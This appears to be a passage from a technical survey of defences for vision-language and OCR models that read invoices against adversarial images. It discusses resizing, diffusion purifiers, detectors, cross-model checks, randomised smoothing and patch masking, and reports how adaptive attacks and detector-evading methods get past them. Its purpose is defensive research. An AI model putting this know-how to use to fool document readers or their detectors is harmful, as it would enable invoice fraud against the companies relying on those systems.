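| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,600 pixels | 6.10% | 19.63% | 22.81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,280 pixels | 9.09% | 16.58% | 32.89% |
| InternVL2.5 | Original | 9.42% | 72.02% | 69.25% |
| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,920 pixels | 10.50% | 67.40% | 67.68% |
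| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,600 pixels | 10.44% | 62.91% | 66.48% |
| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,280 pixels | 10.83% | 48.89% | 63.89% |

Shrinking pages helped Qwen2.5-VL a great deal against an attacker who hadn't planned for it. The multi-size attack nearly doubled the success rate at 1,280 pixels but was somewhat less successful at the original size. Shrinking helped InternVL2.5 much less, and the multi-size attack undid most of that benefit. InternVL2.5 already resizes every page to fit its grid of tiles, so the watermarks used against it had to survive one resizing step from the start.

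The 32.89% for Qwen2.5-VL is probably well below what an attacker could achieve. The multi-size attack has to work at several sizes at once, whereas an attacker who knows the limit can optimise for that size alone. Resizing gave Pix2Struct little protection against attackers who knew about it. The model shrinks a letter-size page to roughly the same size as the 1,280-pixel limit does, but Pintore and colleagues still made it output their chosen phrase for nearly every invoice by computing gradients through the resizing.

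Shrinking also lowers accuracy somewhat. At 1,280 pixels, a digit on our invoice would be about 12 pixels high instead of 21. On pages with a plain watermark, Qwen2.5-VL's ANLS fell only from 0.858 to 0.840, and InternVL2.5's barely changed. The success rates don't reflect this loss, because they exclude any question that the model got wrong on the clean, shrunken page. The loss would be larger on pages with small print, where misread digits would do a company the most harm.

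### Purification with generative models

Purification uses a generative model to reconstruct the image before the main model processes it. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds random noise to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures, then removes the noise.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, introduced DiffCAP, which chooses the amount separately for each image. It adds noise in small steps until the image encoder's vector stops changing much from one step to the next, and then removes the noise. This takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

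Fu and colleagues tested both methods on LLaVA-1.5 with 500 images each from TextVQA (text in photographs) and VQAv2 (general questions). The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels and was not adapted to the defence.

| Defence | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
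| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

Both purifiers almost cancelled the attack, but they lowered scores much more on reading text than on general questions about images. With DiffCAP, LLaVA lost 24% of its clean score on TextVQA and 6% on VQAv2. With DiffPure, it lost 44% and 10%. Purifiers redraw the image, which preserves large objects better than small letters. On an invoice, a purifier could also change one digit into another even without an attack, and the result would still look sharp.

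Under attack, DiffCAP scores far higher on TextVQA than the adversarially trained encoder FARE, which scores 10.9%. The comparison is unfair to FARE because the attack on it used gradients through FARE itself, whereas the attack on DiffCAP used gradients through an unprotected model.

Fu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, with a budget of 8 levels. LLaVA's TextVQA score with DiffCAP fell only from 25.1% to 24.3% when the attack approximated the purifier's gradient, and to 21.7% when it also averaged over the noise. But these attacks look weak, because they left LLaVA with almost 9% on TextVQA without a defence, while the main test's attack reduced its score to zero with half the budget.

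According to Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the usual gradient approximation also works poorly for diffusion purifiers because it treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, when it actually redraws the image from noise. They instead computed gradients through a simpler diffusion purifier and averaged them over its randomness. They then tested the resulting images, without further changes, on other purifiers in front of the same image classifier.

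With a perturbation budget of 4 levels, these attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion, counting only images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which purifier a company uses, and switching between purifiers at random would offer little protection. However, the attacker in this test did know the classifier behind the purifier.

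*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy under attack on a set of small object pictures fell from the originally reported 70.64% to about 46.84% when later researchers used full gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps and cut its worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. That attack processed only 16 images a day on each high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why so many purifiers have not been thoroughly tested. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, a purifier for models that take both images and text, but thorough tests are so slow that a purifier may remain unbroken only because nobody has attacked it properly.

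For OCR, Kumar and colleagues tested TopoReformer, which compresses each character image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. They trained it so that the codes preserve which images are close to each other. TopoReformer reduced the success rate of the FAWA watermark attack from about 99–100% to between 44% and 88% across five OCR models. The attack still often produced the attacker's chosen text, even though the test did not adapt FAWA to the defence.

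The adaptive tests used single handwritten characters. On letters, the attack's success rate was 84% when it approximated the defence's gradient, 28% when it averaged over random changes, and 44% when it did both. The relevant figure is 84%, because an attacker can choose whichever method works best, although Kumar and colleagues take the lower figures as evidence of robustness.

### Detectors and second readers

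A detector flags pages that may have been altered so that a person can check them. Athalye and colleagues examined one method that measures how far an image's internal vectors lie from those of its neighbours. It missed adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Attackers can also include a detector in their search, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) presents a modified form of PGD for this purpose.

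False alarms are a problem even if the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a month, of which 10 are tampered with, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 1,009 invoices to find nine tampered ones. Ordinary stamps, watermarks and scanner noise could easily push the false alarm rate above 1%.

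Comparing two different models' answers is a more promising check. In Han and colleagues' transfer test, watermarks made to attack Qwen2.5-VL harmed InternVL2.5 little more than a plain watermark did. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly all of its correct answers on pages with the attack watermarks, so the two models would usually disagree, and a person could then check the page.

The check would also create extra work on unaltered pages. On clean DocVQA pages, Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of questions correctly and InternVL2.5 answered 92%. The two would therefore disagree on between 3% and 13% of questions, depending on how often they get the same ones wrong.

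An attacker who has both models' weights could compute one perturbation against both, a case that Han and colleagues' transfer test doesn't cover. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to make both models give the same false amount, because two unrelated wrong answers would still differ. That requires a targeted attack, which is much harder than an untargeted one.

Many PDFs store the page's text as characters as well as instructions for drawing it, so software can also compare the model's answer with the total in the embedded text. This would expose a perturbation that changes only the image. But a supplier who creates the file controls both parts, and could store "$9,250.00" as invisible text behind a page that shows "$1,250.00". A plain scan has no embedded text. Comparing the answer with the company's own purchase order works for scans too, and the supplier can't edit the order.

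### Randomised smoothing

The evidence for all the defences described so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the output. Randomised smoothing, the certified method that scales best to large networks, replaces one reading of an image with a vote over many noisy copies.

The system adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the top label wins with probability p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

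R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is a Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof works because a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can move only a limited share of the votes.

Nobody can measure p exactly, so the system estimates a lower bound from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives the same answer for all 100 noisy copies of our invoice. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.933, and R is 0.5 × 1.50 = 0.75. If the model gave the same answer for all of 10,000 copies, R would be about 1.6.

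These distances are tiny for a full page. A radius of 0.75 covers a change of one brightness level in about 36,600 of the invoice's 11.2 million colour values. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels moves the image a distance of 105, or 140 times the certified radius. Changing a corner patch by 96 levels moves the image a distance of 166.

Raising σ would increase the radius if the model still read the noisy copies the same way. But the standard deviation of 0.5 in this example is already half the full brightness range, and few of the 100 copies would have legible 11-point digits. The model's readings would be unlikely to agree, so the radius would shrink or disappear.

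### From labels to free text

Voting works well when the model assigns each noisy copy one of a few labels. With free text, correct answers in different formats can split the vote. Suppose the model reads "$1,250.00" from 40% of the copies, "1,250.00" from 35% and "$1,259.00" from 25%. No string has a majority, so the system can't certify anything, although the model read the right amount from three-quarters of the copies.

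Voting on each character separately doesn't solve this. If three copies give "1,290", "1,950" and "9,250", the majority at each position produces "1,250", which none of the copies gave. That is the right total in this example, but the same procedure could also produce a wrong one.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore group the answers by meaning before counting the votes. They use a second language model to check whether each new answer is equivalent to an earlier one. In the example above, the first two answers would form one group with 75% of the votes.

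The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for them. If q is the lower bound on the winning group's share of the votes and the judge errs at rate e, the lower bound on its true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.75 and e = 0.05, p is 0.78. The proof assumes that there are only two groups and that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. The second assumption could fail for an invoice. If the judge always treats "$1,259.00" as equivalent to "$1,250.00", the vote will look unanimous no matter how many copies have the wrong digit. For amounts, a simple program that removes the currency sign and compares the numbers would be safer than a language model.

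Their experiments certify only whether LLaVA 1.6's reply to a harmful request is harmful or harmless, which is much simpler than certifying an answer. They used σ = 0.5 and drew up to 10,000 copies per image. With 100 copies, the radius was about half as large as with 10,000, and certification took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors. A run with 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds.

The loss in performance looks manageable here because the task suits smoothing unusually well. A model can refuse to explain how to rob a bank without seeing the picture clearly, and in these tests the picture could be unrelated to the request. To read an invoice total, however, a model needs the detail that the noise destroys.

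*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies an earlier stage of the model, the encoder. It adds noise to the image and smooths the encoder's output, then guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the clean image's vectors and those of any attacked image within a given Euclidean distance of it. This guarantee is directly relevant to Han and colleagues' attack, which lowers that similarity. In Donut, one such guarantee could cover every question about a page, because the visual tokens don't depend on the question.

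However, a guarantee about the vectors doesn't ensure that the output text stays the same. If "$1" and "$9" have nearly equal scores at the first step of the answer, a very small change to the visual tokens may make the decoder switch between them. A full certificate would also have to bound how much the decoder's scores change at every step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole process, including token-by-token decoding, as still challenging.

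### Masking out a patch

Patches need a different kind of certificate because they can change pixels by a large amount, but only within a small area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions on the masked images. The defender must assume a maximum patch size and choose masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

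The system classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it adds a second mask to each masked image that produced a minority label, trying every mask in the set one at a time. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the system returns it, on the assumption that the first mask had hidden the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

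The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If someone adds a patch to such an image, at least one mask hides it completely, and the classifier gives the correct label under that mask combined with any second mask. The method rejects a wrong minority label because one of the second masks also hides the patch, and the classifier then gives the correct label. On ImageNet photographs, the method labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Pintore and colleagues' corner patch is smaller, covering 1.7% of a letter-size page.

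A photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog when two masks cover parts of it. But an invoice may show its total only once, and one of the masks will cover it. The model then can't read the total, so the page fails the test for a certificate even if nobody has attacked it. To pass, the page would need at least three copies of the total, far enough apart that no two masks could cover them all.

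Masking could introduce errors on clean pages. Suppose one mask hides the total, and the model guesses "$1,150.00" from the other amounts. If it makes the same guess under every second mask, the system treats the first mask as having removed a patch and returns "$1,150.00", even though the model gave the right answer under all the other masks. Pinto and colleagues blanked out answers on training pages and found that Pix2Struct and Donut are prone to this kind of guess.

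The system could let the model report that an answer is hidden, then exclude those replies from the vote. But an attacker could use a patch to trigger the same reply, which would invalidate the proof. The guarantee does not apply to an adversarial watermark, because its strokes run across the whole page and no single mask can cover them.
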